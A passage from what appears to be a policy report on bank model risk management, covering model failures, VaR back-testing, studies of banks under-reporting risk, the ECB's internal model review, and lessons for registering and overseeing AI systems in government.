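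Ordinary monitoring might also have missed the error. If the bank wrongly refuses a borrower, the borrower may fall further behind and lose the house, and the refusal will then look correct in the bank's records. Staff could have caught the error by recalculating the fees for a sample of refused applications.

### What the four cases have in common

| Case | Known to people who could check it? | Testing | What happened to objections | Source of the error |
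|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan | Yes, validators approved it | Limited back-testing | Validators asked for repairs that never came | Spreadsheet formula and manual data entry |
| Silicon Valley Bank | Yes, auditors and supervisors knew of problems | No back-testing | Auditors lacked the standing to get changes | Poorly supported assumption |
| AXA Rosenberg | Yes, it was central to the business | Inadequate checks of the code | A senior official suppressed the error | Mismatched units |
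| Wells Fargo | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | The bank knew for years before acting | Fee calculation |

In at least three of the cases, people who could have checked the model knew about it. More complete lists of models would have done little to help these firms, but validators or auditors with the power to stop a model might have helped a lot. The failure of Wells Fargo's tool is the one that a wider list had the best chance of preventing, because a bank could easily have regarded the tool as routine software and left it off its list.

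A model's sophistication was a poor predictor of failure. JPMorgan's portfolio was complex and AXA Rosenberg's model was advanced for its time, but a careful reader with a calculator could have understood the known errors in both. A rule that selected only the most advanced models would probably have missed the mortgage tool and the deposit assumption.

### What case reports leave out

These patterns come from four failures that were serious enough for an official investigation, and investigators rarely write reports on models that worked. Suppose banks approve 1,000 models, four fail badly, and investigators find that the banks rushed three of those four approvals. If the banks rushed 400 of the 1,000 approvals, the failure rate was 0.75 percent for rushed models and about 0.17 percent for the others, so haste looks dangerous. If they rushed 750, the rate was 0.4 percent for both groups,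 and haste made no difference. Case reports don't include the total number of rushed approvals, so readers can't use them to tell which is true.

The argument about influence has the same gap, because validators may also lack authority at many banks whose models never cause a disaster. The JPMorgan case is strong evidence that a bank can list and review a model and still suffer a huge loss from the way people use it, but it cannot show how often listing and review succeed.

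Causes are also hard to separate after a single failure. The Federal Reserve acknowledged this about Silicon Valley Bank, where managers' decisions, the design of the rules, supervision and rising interest rates all played a part. It was also reviewing its own supervision, which gave it an interest in the outcome, though its findings were unflattering. In the JPMorgan case, four of the London staff most closely involved refused to speak to the Subcommittee, and its account of their motives rests on emails, recorded calls and notes from the bank's investigation.

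Large financial losses are also more likely to attract an investigation than harm spread over many customers. JPMorgan's losses became public within months, but the mortgage tool produced wrong refusals for years, and the public learned of them when the bank reported its own error.

Prevented failures are the hardest to see. If JPMorgan's managers had accepted the $6.3 billion estimate in early March 2012 and made the traders sell, the loss might have been much smaller and the Senate would have had little to investigate. People at the bank might have remembered the estimate as a false alarm.

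## Statistical studies of bank models' accuracy and of banks' incentives

Unlike case reports, statistical studies can cover every day or every loan for which a group of banks made a forecast, including forecasts that turned out well. Researchers have concentrated on estimates of value-at-risk and the probability of default, because banks record these forecasts and the outcomes are known within a day and a year, respectively. Both estimates also help determine how much capital a bank needs, so supervisors check these models more closely than most others, and banks have more to gain from a low estimate.

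### What a year of back-testing can show

Supervisors call a day on which losses exceed VaR an exception. A correct 99 percent model should average 2.5 exceptions in a trading year of 250 days. Assuming that the days are independent of one another, the chance of exactly k exceptions in a year is

P(k) = C(250, k) × 0.01^k × 0.99^(250 − k),

where C(250, k) is the number of ways to pick k days out of 250. A correct model has an 8 percent chance of no exceptions at all and an 11 percent chance of five or more.

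The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, uses this formula to sort models into zones. Its *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* puts a model with up to four exceptions in 250 days in the green zone, one with five to nine in the amber zone (formerly yellow), and one with ten or more in the red zone. A bank whose model is in the red zone needs a third more capital for the same measured risk than a bank whose model is in the green zone. The table gives the chance that a model ends up in each zone, depending on how often losses really exceed its estimates.

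| True share of days with an exception | Green (0–4) | Amber (5–9) | Red (10 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (correct model) | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
| 2% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 3% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 5% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

A model that fails twice as often as it should has a 44 percent chance of staying in the green zone for the year. If supervisors used a stricter cutoff and flagged every model with three or more exceptions, they would miss only 12 percent of these bad models, but they would also flag 46 percent of the correct ones. The Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) acknowledged that no single cutoff keeps both errors low, so the committee created the middle zone, in which a supervisor asks the bank for more information before acting.

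More data would help. With four years of data, or 1,000 trading days, a supervisor could set the cutoff at 15 exceptions. This would wrongly flag a correct model about 8 percent of the time and miss a model that produces exceptions at twice the expected rate about 10 percent of the time. But few banks keep the same model and the same kind of portfolio for four years.

The longer test works because a correct model should produce ten exceptions in that time. At the 0.1 percent annual chance used in the earlier example of a frontier catastrophe, it would take 10,000 years of records from one model to expect ten events. A hiring or lending system with thousands of users could produce enough errors for such a test within weeks, if someone finds out what the right answers were.

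### Too cautious in calm years, too low in a crisis

*How Accurate are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?* (Berkowitz and O'Brien, 2001) provided the first direct evidence on the VaR forecasts that banks actually used. It compared the daily forecasts of six large US banks with their trading results, mostly from January 1998 to March 2000. Correct models would have produced about 36 exceptions in the 3,640 daily forecasts, but there were only 16. Fourteen of those came between August and October 1998, after Russia defaulted on its debt. The exception rate was 3.6 percent in those three months and below 0.1 percent in the rest of the period.

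The banks' models drew on detailed information about tens of thousands of positions. Berkowitz and O'Brien compared them with GARCH, a standard statistical method whose forecast rises after large gains or losses and falls after quiet days. Their version used only each bank's past trading results. It had an average exception rate of about 1 percent, and its worst misses were about as large as the banks', although its estimates were generally lower. In the 1998 crisis, its estimates rose by 80 to 250 percent at four of the five banks that had exceptions, while the banks' own estimates changed by −20 to +30 percent. The comparison slightly favours GARCH, because about a quarter of its forecasts were for days whose results had been used to fit it.

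Canadian banks were even more cautious. In *Do banks overstate their Value-at-Risk?*, Pérignon, Deng and Wang (2008) used annual reports to study 7,354 trading days at the six largest Canadian banks. They found two exceptions, whereas correct models would have produced 74. They estimated that the banks overstated their risk by 19 to 79 percent, partly because the banks added up the risks of different businesses without allowing enough for gains in one to offset losses in another.

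Part of this apparent caution arises because many banks counted fees in their daily trading results but left them out of VaR. Suppose a bank's VaR is $10 million, and it loses $11 million on its positions and earns $2 million in fees on the same day. It reports a loss of $9 million, so the day doesn't count as an exception. The Basel Committee now also has banks calculate what they would have gained or lost if the previous evening's positions had stayed the same, and use whichever method gives more exceptions.

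Banks' VaR estimates were no longer conservative during the financial crisis. O'Brien and Szerszeń (2014), in *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk*, studied daily data from five large US banks, beginning in the early 2000s for all but one of them. Before June 2007, most of the banks had almost no exceptions, and average VaR was roughly twice what it needed to be. After that date, losses exceeded VaR on 2.7 to 4 percent of days at three banks, 5 percent at a fourth and 10 percent at the fifth. Ten percent is about 25 exceptions a year, far into the red zone.

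Over the whole period, four of the five banks had exception rates that did not differ significantly from 1 percent. Their models overstated risk for years and then understated it when an accurate figure would have been most useful, but the average exception rates made them look accurate. The exceptions also came in clusters, which violates the Basel zones' assumption that exceptions on different days are independent.

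The models adjusted slowly because of their design. Most banks used historical simulation, in which a bank applies the market movements of the past few years to its present positions and takes the loss at the 1 percent mark as its estimate. The banks used between one and five years of history and added new data about a month late on average, so the calm years continued to lower their estimates. GARCH had fewer exceptions in the crisis, and they didn't cluster. But a bank can't use it to identify which positions are dangerous, and the three better banks' own models were better at predicting how much the next day's results would swing.

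The later version of the study, O'Brien and Szerszeń (2017), *An evaluation of bank measures for market risk*, reports that the banks became overly conservative again after the crisis. A validator who back-tested one of these models in 2006 would probably have found no exceptions and had no statistical reason to object. To find the weakness, the validator would have needed to ask how quickly the estimate would rise if markets became turbulent, and to test it on data from 1998.

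### Trading risk at banks short of capital

A bank that reports a lower VaR saves capital immediately and faces a penalty only later, if enough exceptions occur. Under-reporting is most attractive to banks that are short of capital. Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, tested whether such banks have more exceptions.

Exceptions suit this purpose because a bank that takes more risk should report a higher VaR, and its losses should still exceed that VaR on one day in a hundred. An unusually high number of exceptions therefore suggests that the bank reported too little risk for its positions, however risky they were.

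Begley and colleagues collected 497 quarterly observations from 16 large US, European and Canadian banks between 2002 and 2013. They compared each bank with itself at other times and removed effects common to all banks in a given quarter. When a bank's equity was one standard deviation lower at the start of a quarter, it had 1.17 more exceptions during that quarter, against an average of 0.54. On their assumptions, such a bank was understating its VaR by about 20 percent. In late 2008, after Lehman Brothers failed, such a bank had about 4.35 more exceptions.

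An honest bank could show the same pattern if the crisis both reduced its capital and made its model worse. To rule this out, Begley and colleagues used the boundary between the green and yellow zones. A bank with three or fewer exceptions in the past three quarters can expect to stay in the green zone and has a strong reason to be careful. A bank with four to eight can expect extra scrutiny anyway, so it loses less by understating its risk. Banks above the boundary averaged 2.38 exceptions in the next quarter, while banks below it averaged 0.28.

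This test is less convincing than the main result. It has only 24 observations above the line, compared with 392 below it. O'Brien and Szerszeń found that exceptions cluster for months when a model is slow to adjust, so a bank with many recent exceptions would tend to have more of them even if it reported honestly. Begley and colleagues argue that model quality would not change abruptly at the line, but 24 observations are too few to show clearly whether exceptions jump there or rise gradually.

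Other work suggests how a bank could lower its reported risk without breaking any rule. In *Strategic Risk-Modelling by Banks*, Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova collected data on the choices inside VaR models, including the simulation method, the holding period and the amount of past data. Reported risk differed systematically with these choices, and banks with little equity tended to choose the less conservative methods. In separate work with more data than Begley and colleagues had, Sizova also found evidence of under-reporting. A validator could find each modelling choice reasonable and still approve a model that the bank had picked because it reported low risk. JPMorgan's new VaR model in 2012 went through such a review.

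### Different estimates for the same borrower

Large companies often borrow from several banks through a syndicated loan. Each bank estimates the probability that the company will default within a year, and their estimates should be similar because the event is the same. Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, used confidential supervisory data to compare 15 banks' estimates on 14,870 loans between 2010 and 2013.

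Some banks were consistently more optimistic than others. The most optimistic bank's estimates were on average 25 percent below the median for the same loan, and the most pessimistic bank's were 69 percent above it. Banks with less capital were more optimistic. When a bank's Tier 1 ratio (its core capital divided by its risk-weighted assets) was one percentage point lower, its estimates were about 0.07 percentage points lower. This is a substantial difference, about a tenth of the typical estimate of 0.7 percent.

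These differences affect how much capital a bank needs. In a typical case from the study, lowering the estimate from 1.5 to 0.8 percent reduces the loan's risk weight from about 90 to 75 percent. With an 8 percent capital requirement, the capital needed for a $100 million loan falls from $7.2 million to $6 million.

Plosser and Santos considered several innocent explanations. Low risk estimates raise a bank's capital ratio, so this effect alone would make optimistic banks look better capitalised, but in the data they had lower capital ratios. Poor skill would produce errors in both directions. A bank that was comfortable with risk might have both little capital and low estimates, but the pattern remained when they compared each bank with itself over time. The pattern was also stronger for larger loans, where a low estimate saves more capital, and for private companies, where there is less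 public information to check the bank's estimates against.

Banks can also disagree honestly. Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues, in *Banking on Disagreement*, used similar Federal Reserve data and found that loans carried higher interest rates when differences in banks' credit models led them to disagree about the borrower. This suggests that some of the disagreement reflects real uncertainty about the borrower. Plosser and Santos compared each bank's estimates only with its peers' estimates, not with actual defaults, so their results leave open whether the optimistic banks were wrong or the others were too cautious.

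### German loans under two sets of rules

For *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021) had data on defaults and could compare estimates that affected a bank's capital requirements with estimates that did not. In 2007 Germany began letting banks use their own default estimates to calculate capital requirements for loans. Of the 1,603 banks in the study, 45 chose to do so. Supervisors had to approve the models for each group of loans, and did so over several years. Meanwhile, the banks also estimated default probabilities for loans that still had fixed risk weights.

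Behn and colleagues found that these banks' estimates of a company's chance of default were 22 to 29 percent lower where capital depended on them. Suppose a machine-tool maker borrows from two of the banks, and both estimate its chance of default in the same year. One bank has approval for its model, so a lower estimate reduces its capital requirement. The other is still waiting for approval, so its estimate does not affect its capital. If the second bank put the chance of default at 0.38 percent, the first would typically put it at about 0.27 to 0.30 percent. At that level of risk, the difference lowers the capital requirement by roughly an eighth to a sixth.

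The lower estimates were also wrong, because loans under the new rules defaulted more often than the banks had predicted. The difference was 0.5 to 1 percentage points, according to an earlier version of the study by Behn and colleagues. The same banks' estimates for loans under the old rules did not have this bias. If the banks had used actual default rates, they would have needed €34.7 billion more capital for the loans under the new rules, an increase of 76 percent.

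The banks charged higher interest rates on the loans under the new rules, even though they had rated those loans as safer, which suggests they knew the loans were riskier than their models estimated. The bias was also largest where it saved the most capital, at banks with little capital to spare and on loans to the safest-looking companies.

The bias could arise without anyone falsifying a number. When a bank moved an existing loan to the new rules, the loan's estimate did not change. The bias appeared mainly in new loans. Behn and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable once people use it as a target. For example, a loan officer may hear that a company is about to lose its largest customer, which its accounts do not yet show. The officer could override the model and raise the estimate, but under the new rules the bank would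 then have to hold more capital. If officers stop making such corrections, the estimates become too low even though the formula has not changed.

Behn and colleagues conclude that simpler rules with less room for discretion may work better. But Germany's old, simple rules required as much capital for a loan to a strong company as for one to a weak company, which gave banks a reason to prefer the riskier loan and its higher interest rate.

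### What follows for measures that trigger duties

The three incentive studies used different data and methods, and each has weaknesses, but all found that banks reported less risk when they had more to gain from doing so. The German study is the most persuasive because it compares estimates for the same company in the same year and checks them against defaults. Together, the three studies are strong evidence that banks skew the measures that determine how much capital they must hold.

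Some AI developers would face a choice similar to the one banks face. A developer that calculates its own training compute, runs its own capability tests, or rates the importance of its own systems can avoid duties by choosing a method that gives a lower result. A regulator should therefore expect bias in any figure that a firm produces about itself and that adds to its obligations.

The researchers' methods suggest ways to detect understated risk. Plosser and Santos compared several banks' estimates of the same risk, as supervisors also do in their own comparison exercises. Behn and colleagues compared the risk banks reported with the interest rates they charged. An AI regulator could similarly compare a developer's safety report with its sales material. If the report rates a model as weak at finding software vulnerabilities but the developer sells it to security firms for that purpose,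 the regulator has good reason to ask for another test.

### Whether validation made a difference

None of these studies measures the effect of validation or of the 2011 guidance. The German banks had to use a model internally for three years before it could qualify, obtain the supervisor's approval, and then validate the model every year. Their estimates were still biased despite these checks. The bias might have been much larger without them, but this cannot be determined from the data, because every loan under the new rules depended on a model that had been through the same checks.

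The loans under the old rules do not provide the missing comparison, because approval of a bank's models also made its capital depend on their estimates. The models for those loans had not yet received approval and their estimates were less biased, but this does not show that approval itself made models worse. Behn and colleagues reasonably attribute the bias to the incentive that came with approval.

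The timing of the US guidance is no more informative. In Begley and colleagues' sample, exceptions fell from 1.52 per quarter in 2007–09 to 0.15 in 2010–13, a period that includes the guidance of April 2011. But calmer markets are enough to explain the fall, since the rate had been only 0.09 in 2002–06, before the guidance.

The studies also cover only models with large sums at stake and recorded outcomes. They contain no evidence about spreadsheets, marketing models or ATM cash forecasts, so they cannot show whether minor models are worth checking.

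The FDIC adopted the 2011 guidance six years after the other two agencies, so researchers could compare the accuracy of models at the banks it supervised with that at similar banks under the other agencies during those years, if the banks kept their forecasts. A large bank could run a better-controlled test itself, because the 2026 guidance allows it to stop validating its immaterial models. It could choose at random which of these to keep validating and record the errors in both groups. After a few years, it would know whether validation had reduced errors, and by how much.

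## Supervisors' reviews and surveys of model oversight in practice

Supervisors can learn more directly how well banks check their models by visiting the banks and reading their files. The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, did this between 2016 and 2021 in what was then its biggest supervisory project.

### The European Central Bank's review

After the financial crisis, supervisors suspected that banks' risk-weighted assets differed partly because of modelling choices, so that one bank could look safer than another with similar loans. According to the ECB's *Targeted Review of Internal Models* (2021), inspectors carried out 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks, which held more than 85 percent of the assets under the ECB's direct supervision.

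The review covered only models that banks used to calculate capital requirements. Inspectors looked at almost every approved model for market risk at 31 banks and for counterparty risk at eight. There were too many credit models to do the same, so the ECB sent the banks a questionnaire, mapped their models and chose those that covered the most lending or showed signs of poor performance. Some of those signs came from the banks' own validators and auditors. The chosen models covered 66 percent of the lending eligible for review.

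The inspectors recorded more than 5,800 findings, or about 29 per investigation, and rated about 30 percent of them severe. Many concerned loss given default, the share of a loan that a bank loses when the borrower defaults.

| Subject of the investigation | Share with at least one severe finding |
|---|---|
| Probability of default, households and small businesses | 67% |
| Loss given default, households and small businesses | 95% |
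| Both estimates, larger companies and financial institutions | 96% |
| Value-at-risk method | About 60% |

Some of the mistakes were simple errors in calculating the average default rate. In one ECB example, a bank grows from 500 borrowers to 2,400 over seven years while its annual default rate falls from 5 to 2.3 percent. The rules require banks to average the seven annual rates, which gives 3.1 percent. Several banks instead divided all their defaults by all their borrowers. In this example that gives 2.7 percent, because the years with low default rates have more borrowers and so count for more. Other banks used only the most recent five years of data. In a second example, that choice leaves out the last recession and halves the estimate from 1.6 to 0.8 percent.

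The ECB concluded that banks could generally keep using their models, but 74 percent of its 253 decisions contained at least one limitation, such as a minimum value for an estimate. It calculated that these limitations, together with the model changes it approved during the review, would raise the risk-weighted assets covered by the models by 12 percent, or about €275 billion. At an 8 percent capital requirement, banks would need €22 billion of extra capital. The median effect was to lower a bank's capital ratio by about half a percentage point.

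The €275 billion is only a rough measure of error. It includes changes that banks had requested themselves and leaves out the effect of repairs they had yet to make. It also excludes what banks did before the inspectors arrived, when some improved their models, withdrew requests for changes that would have failed, or asked to return to simpler methods. This suggests that the prospect of a thorough inspection changed behaviour, although the ECB didn't count these cases.

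### How well the banks had checked their own models

The ECB also used documents, questionnaires and short visits to review how 55 of the banks governed their credit models. All 55 banks received letters, which together listed 639 practices that departed from the ECB's reading of the rules. Twenty-one banks also received binding decisions for outright breaches, and internal validation was the most common subject.

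Few banks had a comprehensive system for managing model risk, and almost half had no principles, or incomplete ones, for documenting models. Validators often lacked suitable tests or thresholds for back-testing and for reviewing overrides. At some banks the validators were not properly independent, and at others the internal auditors lacked staff or skills. All eight investigations of counterparty risk models led to findings about validation or governance.

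The banks the ECB reviewed were large, their models already had supervisors' approval, and the law required them to validate those models. The results are therefore strong evidence that a bank can have validators, policies and approvals and still make basic errors. They are weaker evidence of how common such errors are, since the ECB chose credit models partly because they seemed to perform badly, and it concentrated on topics that it expected to cause unjustified differences between banks. Inspectors will find more calculation errors if they look for them than if they look for unfair refusals. Some findings also arose because national supervisors had interpreted the same rule differently, so a bank might have been following its old supervisor's advice.

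The ECB also did not inspect any bank without validators, so its findings don't measure how much validators help. It made 29 findings per investigation, and without validators it might have made 60, or only 30. The ECB could learn more by revisiting a random sample of models, including minor ones, and recording which errors the bank's own validators had already caught.

### Giving every bank the same portfolio

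Supervisors can also test models without visiting the banks. They compare different banks' estimates of the same risk, as Plosser and Santos did in their study of syndicated loans.

In 2013 the Basel Committee compared how 32 large international banks assessed the risk of loans to governments, banks and companies. The banks mostly agreed on which borrowers were riskier but disagreed on how risky they were. The differences would change a 10 percent capital ratio by less than one percentage point at 22 of the banks and by up to about two points at the outliers. The Committee also compared banks' measurements of trading risk, using the same hypothetical positions for each bank.

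The European Banking Authority (EBA), which drafts technical standards for EU banks, now compares the results of banks' models every year. It uses hypothetical trades for market risk and mainly banks' real portfolios for credit risk. The ECB used the EBA's results to choose models for its own review, and later to estimate what the review had achieved. It calculated that the limitations it imposed on models would considerably narrow the differences between banks' estimates of loss given default for large companies and financial institutions, especially on unsecured loans.

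But much of that narrowing was automatic. Suppose three banks estimate that they would lose 25, 35 and 50 percent of the same unsecured loan if the borrower defaulted. The supervisor then sets a minimum of 45 percent, which was the standard value for many of these loans. The estimates become 45, 45 and 50 percent, and the gap shrinks from 25 points to five without anyone learning more about how much the banks would really lose.

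An AI regulator could use this method by giving several hiring systems the same invented applications. The comparison would reveal a system that disagreed with the others, but not a fault they all shared.

### British banks and the 2023 expectations

Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) has published much less about how well banks meet its expectations in SS1/23. In *UK Deposit Takers Supervision*, a letter to bank chief executives, Gerken and Wallis (2026) told firms with identified shortcomings to make fixing them a priority, but did not disclose how many firms had shortcomings or how serious they were.

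The PRA (2025) discussed AI and machine learning with risk officers from 21 firms in October 2025. *The PRA’s AI roundtable*, by the consultancy Jaywing, reports that the regulator had found firms applying several core expectations inconsistently, particularly for AI models that are opaque or change quickly. One problem was that firms rated the importance of models inaccurately, which distorts a bank's view of its total model risk.

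That same month, another consultancy, Oliver Wyman (2025), met heads of model risk management from ten British banks and building societies. It concluded that early experiments with AI had exposed gaps in how firms classified, listed, monitored and validated models. The participants were describing their own departments in private, so they had little reason to invent problems. But both consultancies sell help with such problems, and neither reported how many models were missing from an inventory.

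### Queues, staff and cost

There are few official figures on the size and cost of whole model inventories. Brown and colleagues give one of the more specific estimates, that validating a stress-test model takes four to eight weeks.

Kurshan, Shen and Chen (2020) wrote in *Towards Self-Regulating AI* that firms promised in their guidelines to review AI models within weeks or months, but that the full approval process often took close to a year or more. One of the three worked at JPMorgan's AI research group. They described their experience of the industry and did not publish a sample of review times.

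Their figure and the earlier one are compatible if a model spends most of the year waiting, since six weeks of validation is less than an eighth of a year. Kurshan and colleagues attribute the delay partly to backlogs and partly to committees for legal, compliance and business questions, each of which may hold further reviews. Every committee wants a final version of the model, so a significant change requested by one can restart the process for all of them. If they are right, a bank could save months by arranging its committees better, without testing any model less thoroughly.

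The amount of work is also growing. Kurshan and colleagues cite reports that the number of models at large financial firms was rising by 10 to 25 percent a year, a rate that would double the number in about three to seven years. They also cite an estimate that US financial firms spent around $80 billion on compliance in a year, but that figure covers every kind of compliance, so it doesn't show what model validation costs.

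Supervisors also have backlogs of models to review. Even before its review, the ECB had too few inspectors to handle banks' requests to approve new and changed models. It completed the review by hiring consultants, moving staff from other inspections and combining 81 of the 200 investigations with reviews of changes that banks had requested. The shortage then got worse, partly because banks needed approval for the fixes the ECB had ordered. The ECB decided to add staff, set stricter priorities, use lighter reviews for less important models and encourage banks to simplify their sets of models. In Britain, Gerken and Wallis promised faster decisions on changes to banks' credit models.

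A regulator that had to approve every consequential AI system would probably face the same problem sooner, because developers update their systems more often than banks change their capital models.

### Generative AI at European banks

The most recent survey figures come from McKinsey's *Evolving model risk management in the age of AI* (2026), which reports that fewer than 30 percent of the European banks surveyed had brought generative and agentic AI into their model risk management. The table gives McKinsey's results for particular steps.

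| Step taken for generative AI | Done | In progress |
|---|---|---|
| Updated model governance | 29% | 36% |
| Updated the definition of a model | 32% | 32% |
| Set standards for validation | 18% | 32% |
| Created a dedicated validation team | 25% | 14% |
| Built dedicated validation tools | 4% | 43% |

All these percentages are consistent with a sample of 28 banks, which would make "4%" one bank and "29%" eight. Even if the sample were random, eight out of 28 would be compatible with a true share from about 15 to 47 percent. Banks that answer a consultancy's survey on model risk may also take the subject more seriously than other banks.

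McKinsey has an interest in the result, since it advises banks on this work. In the same article it recommends automating validation, which it estimates can cut the time needed by 30 to 50 percent. The banks also described themselves, so a bank that has rewritten its policy can report that it has updated its governance even if no one has tested a language model under the new policy. The gap between the first and last rows suggests that banks are writing rules faster than they are building the means to apply them.

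The 70 percent may include banks that barely use generative AI and banks that control it through cybersecurity, vendor checks or a separate AI committee. But about a third of the banks surveyed had neither updated their definition of a model nor started to, so their staff may not know whether a tool that summarises complaints belongs in the inventory.

McKinsey found that the number of validations at these banks had risen by more than 10 percent in a year, and about 80 percent of the banks expected more models to need validation the following year. Some were replacing scheduled reviews of minor models with reviews that start only when something changes, much as the 2026 US guidance allows.

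### Whether validation delays useful tools

The most detailed complaint about delay concerns software that looks for money laundering and customers under sanctions. The Bank Policy Institute (2021) wrote to US agencies that some examiners had told its members to apply the 2011 guidance to these tools "to the letter". It said that banks that validated every change before using it suffered "substantial delays" in responding to new criminal methods. It added that they spent time recording whether their software could catch improbable spellings such as "N0Rth K0Re@", and struggled to switch off rules that rarely led to a useful report.

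The Bank Policy Institute gave no figures for the length or cost of the delays, though its examples are specific. Some of its evidence suggests that the guidance alone was not to blame, because the institute's members had read the same text very differently. Several counted nearly all their anti-money-laundering tools as models, while others counted far fewer. Only some allowed waivers or faster approval. The institute also accepted that the guidance could improve models for credit, capital and liquidity.

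Supervisors had answered much of the complaint two months earlier, when the OCC (2021) explained that banks could use the flexibility in the guidance, including in validation, to update these tools quickly and try new approaches. The 2011 text had also allowed a bank to use a model before completing its validation, with extra controls. The dispute was therefore mainly about how examiners and cautious banks applied the text. The institute wanted the agencies to train their examiners on this flexibility. That was reasonable, because a bank gains little from the flexibility if its examiner doesn't recognise it.

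The institute's argument about materiality is less convincing. It wrote that errors in these tools usually affect a bank's finances less than errors in capital models do. That may be true, but people outside the bank are harmed when a tool misses a payment to a trafficking ring, and also when a better tool spends a year in a queue.

By 2024 the institute was stressing how adaptable the guidance was. In a paper responding to the US derivatives regulator's questions about AI, the Bank Policy Institute (2024) argued that banks' existing methods provided a framework for managing it. The institute admitted that generative models are hard to validate, because they accept almost any input and vendors may not disclose the training data. But it said banks could compensate with monitoring, comparison with other tools, and red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. This position is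 compatible with the institute's earlier one, and both would spare banks from stricter rules.

In late 2025 the Bank of England held three meetings with banks and insurers about what was holding back their use of AI (Bank of England, 2026). QA Financial's *BoE sharpens focus on AI governance and testing in financial services* reports that some firms said their risk departments remained cautious and that current model risk methods might not be sustainable as AI spreads. But most participants saw no need so far for detailed rules on AI, according to RegAlert.

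An invented example shows what information would settle the argument. A bank has a new fraud model that will save $200,000 a month if it works. The model has a 20 percent chance of containing a fault that would cost $3 million before anyone noticed, and validation would certainly find the fault. Validation therefore prevents an expected loss of $600,000. Each month of delay costs an expected $160,000, the monthly saving multiplied by the 80 percent chance that the model works. The review is worthwhile if it takes less than about four months. If it takes a year, the expected cost of delay is about $1.9 million, more than three times the expected loss it prevents.

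If only 2 percent of such models had the fault, the review would have to be finished in about nine days. The answer depends mostly on how often validation finds something serious, and neither the banks' complaints nor the supervisors' replies include that rate. A bank could calculate it for each type of model by recording how long every review took, what the validators found and whether anyone changed the model as a result.

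## AI registers and use-based rules outside banking

Few organisations outside banking have model validators or examiners, but many use formulas to decide what happens to people. Governments in the United States and Europe have tried to list these systems, or to attach duties to important uses regardless of the technology. Most of these governments have not given anyone the access that a bank examiner has.

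### Harm from simple systems

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency began using a system called MiDAS to look for fraud. MiDAS compared workers' reports with their employers' and sent the worker a questionnaire when the two disagreed. Many questionnaires went to online accounts that people no longer checked. If a worker didn't reply in time, MiDAS could issue a fraud finding automatically, and the agency demanded the benefits back with a penalty of up to four times the amount.

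The state later reviewed about two years of these decisions. It reversed 85 percent of the 40,195 that the system had made alone and 44 percent of the 22,589 in which staff were involved. An earlier, partial review of the automated decisions had found an error rate of 93 percent. The problem became known through workers' appeals, their lawyers and a federal lawsuit in 2015.

The Epic sepsis model is a regression formula, like the loan formula in earlier sections but with more inputs. Hundreds of US hospitals had it in their patient-record software to warn staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Wong and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested it on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. It missed 67 percent of the 2,552 cases of sepsis. It also raised alerts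 in 18 percent of all stays, and only about one in eight of those patients had sepsis. Epic replied that a hospital needs to tune the model before using it. This is another reason for each hospital to test a purchased model on its own patients, as the 2011 guidance asked banks to test purchased models on their own customers.

The Dutch tax authority gave applications for childcare benefit a risk score and sent the highest-scoring ones to officials for review. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), one input was whether the applicant was a Dutch national, and the officials received no explanation of a high score. Parents who had made small mistakes often had to repay the whole benefit. By an early official estimate, the authority wrongly treated about 26,000 parents as fraudsters. Investigators found some of these families by other means, so the figure is not the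 score's error rate. Parents and their lawyer, the national ombudsman and journalists exposed the affair. It contributed to the collapse of the government, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026).

All three systems would fall far below any compute threshold for advanced AI. A list of consequential systems could have included them, but listing MiDAS would not have shown that it was usually wrong. Someone had to check its decisions. A small sample would have been enough, because a reviewer could have expected to find eight or nine errors in ten automated decisions picked at random.

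### The US federal inventory

A 2020 executive order required US federal agencies to list their uses of AI, and Congress made the requirement law in 2022. The Office of Management and Budget, part of the White House, collects the lists. The combined list for 2025 has 3,611 entries, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). It leaves out the intelligence agencies and the Defense Department. The Defense Department separately reported 378 uses as of February 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a Government Accountability Office report on military AI.

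The growth of the list is a poor measure of how much AI use has grown. Government Executive reported a rise of 105 percent in a year, from 1,757 entries. Brookings put the rise at 69 percent, which fits the 2024 total of 2,133 in PYMNTS's *Washington Is Putting AI to Work Across Federal Agencies*. NASA went from 18 entries to 425. A spokeswoman told FedScoop (*Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*) that NASA had started to report research projects and that its actual use had not changed much. Without NASA, the 69 percent rise would be about 51 percent.

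Like banks, agencies put more effort into the entries that matter most. OMB considered it impractical to list every use of ordinary commercial software, so under its *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) agencies certify common uses in bulk. They must list each "high-impact" use separately and apply safeguards to it, including testing before use, monitoring and a way for people to appeal.

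A use is high-impact if the AI's output is the "principal basis" for a decision with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. Each agency decides which of its own uses qualify. Agencies labelled 445 uses high-impact in 2025, including 215 at the Department of Veterans Affairs. FedScoop reported that the health department labelled only two of its nearly 450 uses high-impact. According to Brookings, Immigration and Customs Enforcement ruled out any use whose output was not the principal basis for a decision, while Customs and Border Protection, which is also part of the Department of Homeland Security, labelled such uses high-impact.

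Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policy, told FedScoop that it would be easier to ask whether AI is part of the decision process at all. Under the present test, an agency could argue that a risk score is never the principal basis for a decision if an official reads it, even if the official nearly always follows it.

### What happened when the label had consequences

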